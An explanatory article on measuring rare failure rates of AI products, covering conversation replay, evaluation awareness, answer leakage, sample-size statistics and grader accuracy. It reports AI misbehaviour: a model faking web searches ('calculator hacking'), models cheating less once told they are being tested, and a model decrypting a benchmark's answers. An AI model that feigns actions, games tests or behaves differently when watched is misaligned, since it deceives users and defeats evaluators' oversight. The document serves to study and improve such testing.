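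In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall steeply to 1.7 per 100,000, but it tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If the behaviour had been recommending a tenfold overdose, a hospital that expected it in one of every 59,000 answers would have seen it in one of every 2,800.

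The method was better at detecting that calculator hacking existed. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a retrospective run of the audit in step 3 showed that it would have found the behaviour before that release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the researchers knew of in that period, so this is weak evidence that the audit would find something rarer.

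### Changed questions or an unfaithful test

A forecast can be wrong because users ask different things after the release, or because the test environment doesn't behave like the product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by replaying GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that real users had held with GPT-5.4 itself. If $F$ is the original forecast, $R$ the rate in this second replay and $P$ the rate in real use, then

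$$\frac{F}{P}=\frac{F}{R}\times\frac{R}{P}.$$

$F$ and $R$ use the same model and test environment, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. $R$ and $P$ involve the same model and period of real use, so a difference between them points to the environment. Suppose $F$ is 20 per 100,000, $R$ is 10 and $P$ is 40. The change in conversations doubled the forecast and the environment cut it to a quarter, leaving it at half the true rate. Because the two errors partly cancelled, someone who compared only $F$ with $P$ would think the test environment was closer to real use than it was.

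The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so it must account for at least an eightfold error in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product. They have since fixed the software, but the published ChatGPT forecasts still contain the error.

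Changes in the conversations mattered less, but still had some effect. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under the same model than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of that variation, but it still suggests taking conversations from the last few weeks rather than from a whole year.

A faithful environment is harder to build for a product that looks things up. If the vendor replays a March question in June, the drug reference may have changed and the child may have gone home. The vendor also can't let an untested candidate write orders in live patient records. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the outside tools. It had access to the original conversation, a copy of the files from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of some services. A judge model then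 compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. A hospital vendor could prepare for this kind of simulation by saving a dated copy of the drug reference and the relevant part of the patient's record with every question.

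The ChatGPT forecasts may not carry over to professional products, because the researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software built on the models. Hospitals and law firms are most likely to have these kinds of conversations. Even for ordinary chat, OpenAI does not expect its version of the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and it still uses expert attacks and targeted tests for those.

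### When the model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model is more careful in tests, the results will understate its failure rate in use. They can also overstate it, if the model misbehaves because it treats nothing in the test as real.

Replayed conversations give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each was real or a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with about 99% or more for every group of standard tests. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In medicine, "A 6-year-old boy weighing 20 kg presents with fever" would probably also look like a test, while "amox dose 20kg??" might not.

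That comparison was in one respect easier than a real forecast, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. Before a release, the earlier replies in each conversation come from an older model, and their style seems to matter. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that which model had written a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like other models judged it. Even regenerating the last nine messages did not remove the effect.

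Newer models are better at spotting tests. Li and colleagues asked 12 models to sort 746 conversations into tests and real use. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near the level of American models within a few months.

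Replaying real conversations may also be losing some of its advantage. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks to GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The 0.76% is a rough baseline because the original traffic came from a mix of models. These figures count only unprompted awareness, so they are not comparable with the 5% for GPT-5.2, which was answering a direct question. Awareness was still far more common in purpose-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Astra expressed it in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo had only three days for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

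Recognising a test does no harm if the model still behaves as it normally would, but the evidence on whether models do so is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that recognising tests had only modest effects on the behaviour of its Sonnet 5 model. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because the situations that arouse it may also be ones where the safe action is easier to see.

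An experiment that changes only what the model is told avoids this problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence at the start saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a reassuring result for an older model may not hold for the next one.

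Anthropic's own audit of the related Claude Mythos 5.2 model is harder to interpret. In 43% of transcripts, the model's internal states linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

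A vendor can check its own cases with little effort by mixing them with real questions, asking the candidate model which are tests, and rewriting the ones that stand out. It can also compare failure rates with and without the runs in which the candidate mentions a test. In OpenAI's comparison, Astra had 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model had mentioned a test. The tasks where a model mentioned a test therefore don't explain Astra's better result, although a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its output.

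### A product that nobody uses yet

A new firm has no conversations of its own to replay, but it may be able to use public ones. *WildChat* is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, gathered by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them to three GPT-5-series models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent traffic. Forecasts based on WildChat were right about which of two models had less of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

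That is surprisingly good for data two or three years old, but the average hides some large errors. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For six behaviours related to tool use and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so they have little in common with the work of a legal research tool that reads 200-page contracts. WildChat is more useful for finding general problems in the underlying model than for estimating how often a professional product will fail.

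Testers can also simulate customers. Alcobaça and colleagues had language models play Nubank customers with card problems and supply the replies from the bank's systems, so that the agent being tested could complete a whole conversation without using a real account. They checked the method on four versions of a card-delivery agent, comparing 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each version. Versions that failed more often with simulated customers generally also failed more often with real ones, but four versions are too few to establish much.

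The bank then used simulation to choose which candidates to test in a live trial, in which some real customers got the new agent and others the old one. One agent developed this way raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 4.9 percentage points. The simulation and the trial measured outcomes such as needless transfers to staff and customer satisfaction, which are common enough to show up in a few hundred conversations. Neither was designed to find rare, serious failures.

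A live trial of a clinical product needs more safeguards. In a small pilot, 20 nurses might each ask ten questions a day for a month, with a pharmacist reading every answer before anyone acts on it. That would give the vendor 6,000 real questions, and the pharmacist's corrections would serve as labels. But the nurses who volunteer may be unusually keen on computers and may word their questions more carefully than their colleagues would.

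The vendor can avoid exposing patients to the candidate system's errors by recording its outputs without showing them to anyone. Suppose a hospital already has a phone line on which nurses ask pharmacists about doses. For three months, staff also type each question into the candidate and store its answer unseen, using the pharmacist's answer as the reference. Because nobody sees the candidate's answers, the vendor can't learn how nurses would respond to them, including whether they would misread them or ask follow-up questions. Nurses also explain things to a pharmacist that they might not type into the system. Still, the vendor can collect real questions paired with pharmacists' answers before its first sale.

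### Patient and client records

The most realistic cases are also the most private. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Software removed account details and other identifying information before the tests, and the researchers published only totals. These steps protect users, but requiring permission also changes whose conversations are tested. If people with embarrassing illnesses refuse permission more often than others, the measured failure rate will be a poor guide to failures on questions about those illnesses.

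Removing names may not be enough to hide identities in medical or legal records. A rare disease and the name of a small town can identify a patient, and a contract's price and closing date can identify a company. Changing such details can alter the right answer. If software replaces a child's date of birth with a random one, a correct dose may become an overdose. It is safer to shift all the dates in a record by the same amount, which preserves the child's age, and to have a pharmacist check the reference answer.

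Often the simplest solution is to run the evaluation harness on the hospital's or law firm's own computers and send the vendor only the counts. The grader has to run there too, since passing a record to an outside language model means sharing it with another company. The vendor then can't read the failures it needs to fix, but staff at the hospital could write a fictional version of each one and check that the candidate still fails on it before sending it out.

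### When the answers leak

A test loses its value if the model has already seen the answers. This usually happens during training, because developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, which may include published tests. A model with web access can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this happening on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Answers had reached the public web through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 also identified which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

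Newer test cases are less likely to have appeared in the model's training data. After GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI worried that some of them had been in its training data, so it built an internal version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. A vendor of legal AI could use judgments published after the model's training data ends, and a vendor of financial AI could use company accounts published in the last week. If the product searches the web, the vendor also has to block pages that discuss the test cases.

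Private cases can leak as well. A vendor that sends its cases to a model provider should check whether the contract lets the provider train on them. Leaks within the company are easier to overlook. If engineers add 50 failed dosing questions to the training data to fix them, the vendor can no longer use those questions to test whether the fix worked on anything else. It needs a second set that the engineers never see, and new cases to replace the ones it uses up.

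Systematically varying the details of stored cases can partly check for leaks. If the candidate gives the right dose for the 20 kg child in the stored case but often gets it wrong for children of 17 kg and 23 kg, it has probably memorised the answer. Similar results for all three children are only mildly reassuring, because the candidate may have learned from leaked cases how to answer that type of question and still fail on types that the test set never included.

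## How many cases are needed

Suppose the maker of the dosing assistant draws 2,000 fresh questions at random from last month's traffic, and the release candidate answers all of them without a critical failure. A system that fails critically once in every 2,000 answers on average would still pass this test 37% of the time. The calculations below assume at first that each case is drawn independently from real use and that the grader makes no mistakes.

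### What a clean test rules out

If the candidate fails critically on a share $p$ of questions, it gets through one random question safely with probability $1-p$, and through $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the test finds at least one failure is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

At a failure rate of one in 1,000, a test of 200 cases has an 18% chance of finding a failure. With 1,000 cases the chance is 63%, and with 2,000 it is 86%.

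The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a clean test. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so $(1-p)^n=0.05$ and $p=1-0.05^{1/n}$. For small $p$ this is close to $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For 2,000 clean cases, the rule gives an upper bound of 0.15%. The 95% describes the reliability of the method and means that, among systems that fail at or above the bound, at most one in 20 would pass the test without a failure.

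| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Testing for a failure rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases. Showing that level 4 failures occur in no more than one in 10,000 outputs takes about 30,000 cases with no such failure.

Some common statistical methods give misleading results when a test finds no failures. The bootstrap, for example, estimates a margin of error by redrawing many samples from the results and measuring how much the failure rate varies between them. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out that if every result is zero, every redrawn sample is too, so the margin of error is zero. The exact bound avoids this problem. Papers that report a two-sided interval use 0.025 instead of 0.05, which raises the upper bound to about $3.7/n$.

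The vendor also has to count only the cases where the failure could occur. *Bounded Loops* (2026) tested automatic checks on the work of AI agents with 209 deliberately broken examples and 62 sound ones, and the checks accepted none of the broken ones. An earlier version of the paper divided by all 271 examples and reported an upper bound of 1.4% on the rate of wrong acceptances. Only a broken example can be wrongly accepted, so the correct bound was 1.8%. Similarly, if only 600 of the 2,000 questions ask for a dose, a test with no dangerous overdoses limits their rate to 0.5% of dosing questions.

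A test that finds no failures can't show that a system never fails. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when failures are rare, exact methods often give a lower limit of zero on the failure rate, and that getting a limit above zero can take a very large number of samples.

### Allowing a few failures

A vendor that insists on a perfect score will reject many good systems. A system whose true failure rate is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance ($0.995^{299}$) of passing the 299-case test. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same figure for this rule.

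The alternative is a larger test that allows some failures. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a guide for statisticians at the US Army Research Laboratory, explains how to calculate such plans. Showing with 95% confidence that equipment works at least 90% of the time, for example, takes 29 runs with no failures, or 46 with one. In general, a plan that allows up to $c$ failures in $n$ cases must satisfy

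$$\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}\le 0.05,$$

where $p$ is the rate to rule out. For a rate of 1%, the plans are as follows.

| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | 46% | 99% |

All four plans give a system that fails 1% of the time less than a 5% chance of passing, but the larger plans are more likely to pass a good system. To give the system that fails 0.5% of the time about an 80% chance of passing, the vendor would need to run roughly 1,950 cases and allow up to 12 failures. A hospital might reasonably feel uneasy about buying a product that has just failed critically 12 times, even though that result is as good evidence of a failure rate below 1% as 299 cases with no failures. The vendor should investigate every failure,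 because one that reveals a fatal and easily repeated error matters more than its effect on the count.

A system can fail such a test even if its true failure rate is below the limit. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a customer-support system with a limit of 2.5% on serious failures. The estimated rate is 1.8%, but the 95% upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence doesn't support accepting the system. A larger test might show that the true rate is below 2.5%.

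### Ten versions and one lucky pass

Suppose engineers produce ten versions of the assistant, each of which fails on exactly 1% of questions, and test each on 299 new cases. Each version has a 4.95% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-0.0495)^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

The vendor could then ship the version that passed by luck and truthfully report no failures in 299 cases. Reusing the same 299 cases for every version can be worse, since the engineers may fix only the failures they see.

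One remedy is to test the chosen version again on unused cases. If the vendor runs only one such test, the chance that a version with a 1% failure rate passes both rounds is about 2% (40% of 5%). Another remedy is to make each of the ten original tests stricter. If each version must complete 528 cases without a failure, the chance that any of ten versions with a 1% failure rate passes is below 5%.

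A similar problem arises when the vendor keeps extending a single test. Suppose it plans 299 clean cases, sees one failure and continues to 473, then sees another and continues to 628. Each plan is valid alone, but a system that fails in 1% of cases has a 9.3% chance of passing at one of the three points. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a rule chosen after seeing the results needs its own error calculation.

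Sequential tests allow the vendor to check the results as often as it likes. Abraham Wald developed the basic method in the 1940s. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, the vendor could compare it with a rate of 0.1%, starting with a score of 1. Each clean case multiplies the score by $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by $0.001/0.01$, or 0.1. The vendor may stop and claim a rate below 1% when the score reaches 20. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most one in 20.

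Checking results repeatedly during testing requires more cases than checking a single fixed set. A candidate needs 332 cases instead of 299 if it has no failures, 587 instead of 473 if it has one, and 842 instead of 628 if it has two. *Bounded Loops* also distinguishes the ordinary bound, which applies to a single fixed set of results, from the bound needed for a log that people inspect repeatedly, which must stay valid at every look.

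### Why variants count for less

The vendor might try to reach 2,000 cases by writing ten versions of each of 200 dosing questions, with different spellings or word order. If the assistant misreads the drug reference for one question, it may fail on all ten versions, and if it gets the first version right, the other nine provide little new evidence.

A standard approximation for the number of independent cases that such a test is worth is

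$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where $m$ is the number of versions per question and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten versions of each question and a correlation of 0.5, 2,000 outputs are worth about 364 independent cases. A clean test then gives an upper bound of about 0.8% instead of 0.15%.

A test with no failures can't show how strong the correlation is, because every outcome is the same. The cautious approach is to count only the 200 questions, which gives a bound of 1.5%. This bound is safe even if the versions always fail together, since the share of outputs that fail can't exceed the share of questions with at least one failing version.

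Different wordings are still worth testing. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The best way to estimate a failure rate is to use 2,000 different questions, each in a real user's words, so that the test also covers the variety of wording.

Cases can also be related in less obvious ways. Zhao lists shared users, incidents and copies of the retrieved documents among the causes. If one outdated page in the drug reference affects 40 test questions, those 40 answers may all be right or all be wrong, so the vendor should record which patient, hospital and source page each case came from. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work in which even small departures from independence significantly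 affected cautious reliability estimates.

For systems that act in several steps, the vendor also needs to know how one attempt affects the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an AI agent that must pass four milestones to do something dangerous. In testing, the agent attempts each milestone ten times and always fails. If any failure sends the agent back to the start, testers can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts at single milestones. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, that limit falls to ten attempts. The calculation assumes that the agent is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than in the test.

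### Sampling high-risk questions separately

Suppose 5% of the assistant's traffic is high-risk, such as questions about doses for premature babies. Only about 100 of 2,000 random questions will be high-risk, and even if the assistant fails on none of them, its failure rate on such questions could still be 3%. The vendor can treat the high-risk questions as a *stratum*, a group of uses that it samples separately, and give them 1,500 of the 2,000 cases.

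The table shows the 95% upper bounds if every answer is clean.

| High-risk cases | Other cases | Bound for high-risk questions | Bound for other questions | Bound for all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,900 | 3.0% | 0.16% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.28% |
| 1,500 | 500 | 0.20% | 0.60% | 0.57% |

With 1,500 high-risk cases, the vendor learns much more about premature babies but much less about everyone else. Even if the other 500 answers contain no critical failures, the true failure rate for those questions could still be 0.6%. Since they make up 95% of traffic, critical failures among them could affect $0.95\times0.60\%$, or 0.57%, of all answers, which is 57 a day at 10,000 answers a day. Somebody must also judge which questions are high-risk before the test. If the most serious risk is actually in ordinary questions about adults taking a drug whose name resembles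 another's, most of the test cases cover the wrong questions.

When the test does find failures, the vendor has to weight each stratum's failure rate by the stratum's share of real traffic. If $W_h$ is that share, $n_h$ the number of cases and $x_h$ the number of failures, the estimated overall rate is $\sum_h W_h x_h/n_h$. Suppose high-risk cases make up 5% of real traffic, and the test finds six failures in 1,500 of them and none in the other 500 cases. Dividing six by 2,000 gives 0.3%, but the weighted estimate is $0.05\times0.4\%$, or 0.02%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends the same correction for existing test sets whose mix of cases differs from expected use. The correction can't account for questions that the test leaves out.

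Combining separate bounds for each stratum can give a far too pessimistic result. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three's pessimism compounds when several bounds are combined. Suppose the vendor divides its traffic into ten equal strata and gets 200 clean answers in each. Each stratum has an upper bound of 1.5%, so the weighted average of the bounds is also 1.5%. But if all ten strata had failure rates that high, 2,000 clean answers would be extremely unlikely. A single calculation across all the strata gives an upper bound of 0.15%.

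### The case against testing for extremely low rates

When the required failure rate is very low, the rule of three requires a discouragingly large number of cases. In 1993, two papers argued that testing could not establish the reliability that engineers wanted from the most critical software. Butler and Finelli, who worked at a NASA research centre, wrote one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, with aircraft controls in mind. Designers of such systems typically wanted a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours.

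A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing over ten hours would run for an average of about ten billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated that one copy would have to run for 1,141,550 years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years. A single failure would give a poor estimate of the rate, so the real test would have to be longer.

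Repairing each fault and predicting further improvement doesn't avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing tends to expose the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. In one program they examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

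Taking a majority vote among several separately written programs doesn't reduce the testing needed either. If each of three programs fails once in a million inputs, and their failures are independent, two will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, shared failures were much more common than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that showing how rarely the versions fail together takes as much testing as showing that the whole system works. The same problem would apply to a vote among three language models, which may well have been trained on many of the same web pages.

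Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose an observer starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate and watches a system run for a time $t_0$ without failing. On one way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ without failing is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the formula gives an even chance of another 1,000 hours without one. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. The same formula can be applied to answers instead of hours. If all the vendor knows is that the dosing assistant passed 2,000 test cases, the assistant has about a 17% chance of getting through its first 10,000 answers without a critical failure.

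### Language models and the limits of testing

Most clinical or legal products can be useful without aircraft-level reliability, and it is feasible to test for a limit of one critical failure in 10,000 answers. If a pharmacist spends ten minutes on each answer, the 30,000 cases needed take 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work, which is expensive but possible for a team. A limit of one in a million would take three million cases and 500,000 hours. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

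The time a language model takes to answer is much less of an obstacle. If one answer takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies can produce three million answers in less than nine hours. Butler and Finelli recognised that systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly are easier to measure. For a system that gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test, their aircraft target would need about 1.3 years of testing rather than a million years. However, they noted that somebody has to decide whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that faster computers had made very large tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging outputs had become more important. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit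 on what testing could show, although others had often attributed one to them.

In other ways the problem is harder for language models. A hospital may not have three million questions on record, and questions written by a model may not have the same mix of mistakes and odd abbreviations as those from nurses. A vendor may also change its model or prompt every few weeks. If grading 30,000 answers takes six months, the results may describe a system the vendor no longer sells.

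### Evidence from before the test

One reply to the 1993 papers is that assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, such as that an earlier version worked well for a year or that the developers used careful methods. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results. The assessor first states how likely each possible failure rate seems, which is called a *prior*, and then updates those probabilities after the test.

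When a test finds no failures, using a supposedly neutral prior to avoid the choice of prior doesn't work well. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different neutral priors can give conflicting results. After 2,000 cases with no failures, treating all failure rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15%, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives about 0.10%.

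*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks the assessor only for the beliefs that they can defend, then finds the worst result among all the priors that fit. Suppose a vendor has evidence that makes it 90% sure the assistant's failure rate is no more than one in 10,000, and it has no opinion about how bad the rate might otherwise be. It then gets 2,000 clean test results and wants the chance that the next 1,000 answers will also be clean. The method of Salako and Muhammad finds the smallest value of

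$$\frac{0.9(1-x_1)^{3000}+0.1(1-x_2)^{3000}}{0.9(1-x_1)^{2000}+0.1(1-x_2)^{2000}},$$

where $x_1$ is at most one in 10,000 and $x_2$ is above it. The worst case has $x_1$ at exactly one in 10,000 and $x_2$ at about one in 1,900. A much higher $x_2$ would probably have produced a failure in the test, and a much lower one would do less harm afterwards.

The vendor can then be at least 89% confident that the next 1,000 answers will be clean, compared with 67% for someone who started by treating all failure rates as equally likely. But the vendor's initial belief alone would have given at least 81%, so the test added only eight percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini found the same dependence on initial belief at a larger scale. After 1,000 hours of testing without failure, an observer can give a system an even chance of running for a million hours without failure only if they believed almost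 as much before the test.

The quality of the earlier evidence therefore matters, and for language models that evidence is often weak. If a development method has produced ten successful products in ten attempts, and the assessor had no previous opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini's formula of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ gives a 92% chance that the next product will also succeed, assuming the products are alike. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that use safe operation before a software change to support claims about the changed system, assuming the change was an improvement. But a new language model can be better on average and worse in one respect, as OpenAI found when calculator hacking tripled between two releases. A vendor can more safely reuse earlier evidence after correcting one page of the drug reference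 than after replacing the model.

The same work on vehicles describes staged deployment, in which an operator starts with limited use and expands it as the record of safe operation grows. A hospital could do this by extending a pharmacist-checked pilot one ward at a time. This produces evidence about the exact version in use, but the vendor still needs about 30,000 answers without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000.

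### Making some failures impossible

The other reply is to design the product so that its safety doesn't depend on a rate too small to measure. *Design for validation*, a paper on aircraft electronics, recommends this. In the dosing assistant, an ordinary program could multiply the child's weight by the dose per kilogram, compare the result with a maximum and insert the number into the answer. If the language model can't write or change that number, its arithmetic errors don't affect the dose.

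Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a program fails rarely from evidence that it contains no faults, which they call evidence for its "probability of perfection". A short dosing program suits the second kind because engineers can inspect every line and perhaps prove that the dose never exceeds the maximum for the weight supplied. The proof doesn't cover a wrong weight in the patient's record or a wrong maximum in the drug reference. Nobody has a comparable proof for everything a language model might write in a paragraph of advice.

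A program can also reject a bad output and make the model try again. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) used this approach to translate ordinary descriptions into a formal language for engineering designs. At the first attempt, 309 of 604 outputs met the language's rules, and all 604 did after a checking program reported the errors and the model revised its work. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.5%, but the checker makes the result more convincing than the count alone, because the system accepts an output only when it passes. The researchers limit their claim to the mix of prompts and models they tested. A design that meets the rules may also fail to do what its user wanted.

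The approach therefore suits failures that a simple rule can define. A program can check that a dose is below the maximum or that a cited case exists in a legal database. It is much harder to write one that recognises when a cited case doesn't support the argument, or when a reassuring answer should have told someone to call an ambulance. Designers can also rely less on the software. Under UK nuclear guidelines in 1993, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater safety had to have separate protection. A hospital can similarly keep a pharmacist's check on high-risk doses. However, multiplying the assistant's failure rate by the pharmacist's miss rate gives the correct combined failure rate only if the pharmacist is no more likely to miss the assistant's typical errors than other errors.

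## Grading outputs when failures are rare

These sample sizes assume that the grader never makes a mistake. Suppose the dosing assistant's vendor runs a release candidate on 100,000 questions and 1,000 of the answers are critical failures. A pharmacist who spent ten minutes on each answer would need about ten years to read them all, so the vendor uses a language model as the grader. With a sensitivity of 90%, the grader flags 900 of the 1,000 failures and misses 100. With a specificity of 95%, it also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 acceptable answers. Only 900 of its 5,850 flags, about 15%, are correct, and a vendor that mistook the flagged share for the failure rate would report 5.85% instead of 1%.

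A more sensitive grader would barely change this. If it caught all 1,000 failures, 17% of the answers it flagged would be failures. Specificity matters far more, because acceptable answers outnumber failures by 99 to one. With a specificity of 99.9%, the grader would flag only 99 acceptable answers, so 900 of its 999 flags would be correct. A pharmacist could check all 999 in about 170 hours, compared with 975 hours for the 5,850.

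### Fixed checks, language models and experts

A fixed check, such as a program that looks up a cited case or adds up a column of figures, costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. A language model with a rubric can grade a paragraph of advice, but its mistakes are harder to predict. Expert graders are slow and also miss errors.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) compares two kinds of fixed check with language models as graders. Ghafouri took 193 correct records of an AI agent working in a simulated hospital system, 56 of them scripted, and made 416 copies, each with one planted error. The benchmark's own grader compared answers and orders with reference solutions. A separate rule checker looked for specific faults, such as an order placed without the required laboratory test. Six open models also graded every record, and the last column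 counts an error as caught if most of them flagged it.

| Planted error | Cases | Benchmark's grader | Rule checker | Majority of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Skipped laboratory test | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported clinical value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 35% |
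| All eight types of error | 416 | 91% | 71% | 87% |

The rule checker caught every error of five types but no wrong codes. Together, the rule checker and the majority vote caught 97% of errors without reference answers. The study can't show how often the two fixed checks raise false alarms, because Ghafouri used only records that both had passed as correct examples.

The language models also needed to see the agent's actions and the data it had retrieved. Given only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and did no better than chance at telling faulty records from correct ones. With the actions and data, they flagged about 7% of correct records. A grader of dosing answers should likewise see the drug reference and the child's weight.

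A language-model grader sometimes catches an error that a fixed check would miss. In *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-built financial spreadsheets, one formula added up the wrong quarters but happened to produce the expected figure. A check on the total would have passed it, but the language-model grader found the mistake. Fixed checks can also catch errors that language models miss, and *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) suggests giving language-model graders a calculator so that they can recompute totals. It makes sense to run fixed checks first, use a language model for everything they can't decide, and have experts measure how accurate both are.

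### How often language-model graders miss serious errors

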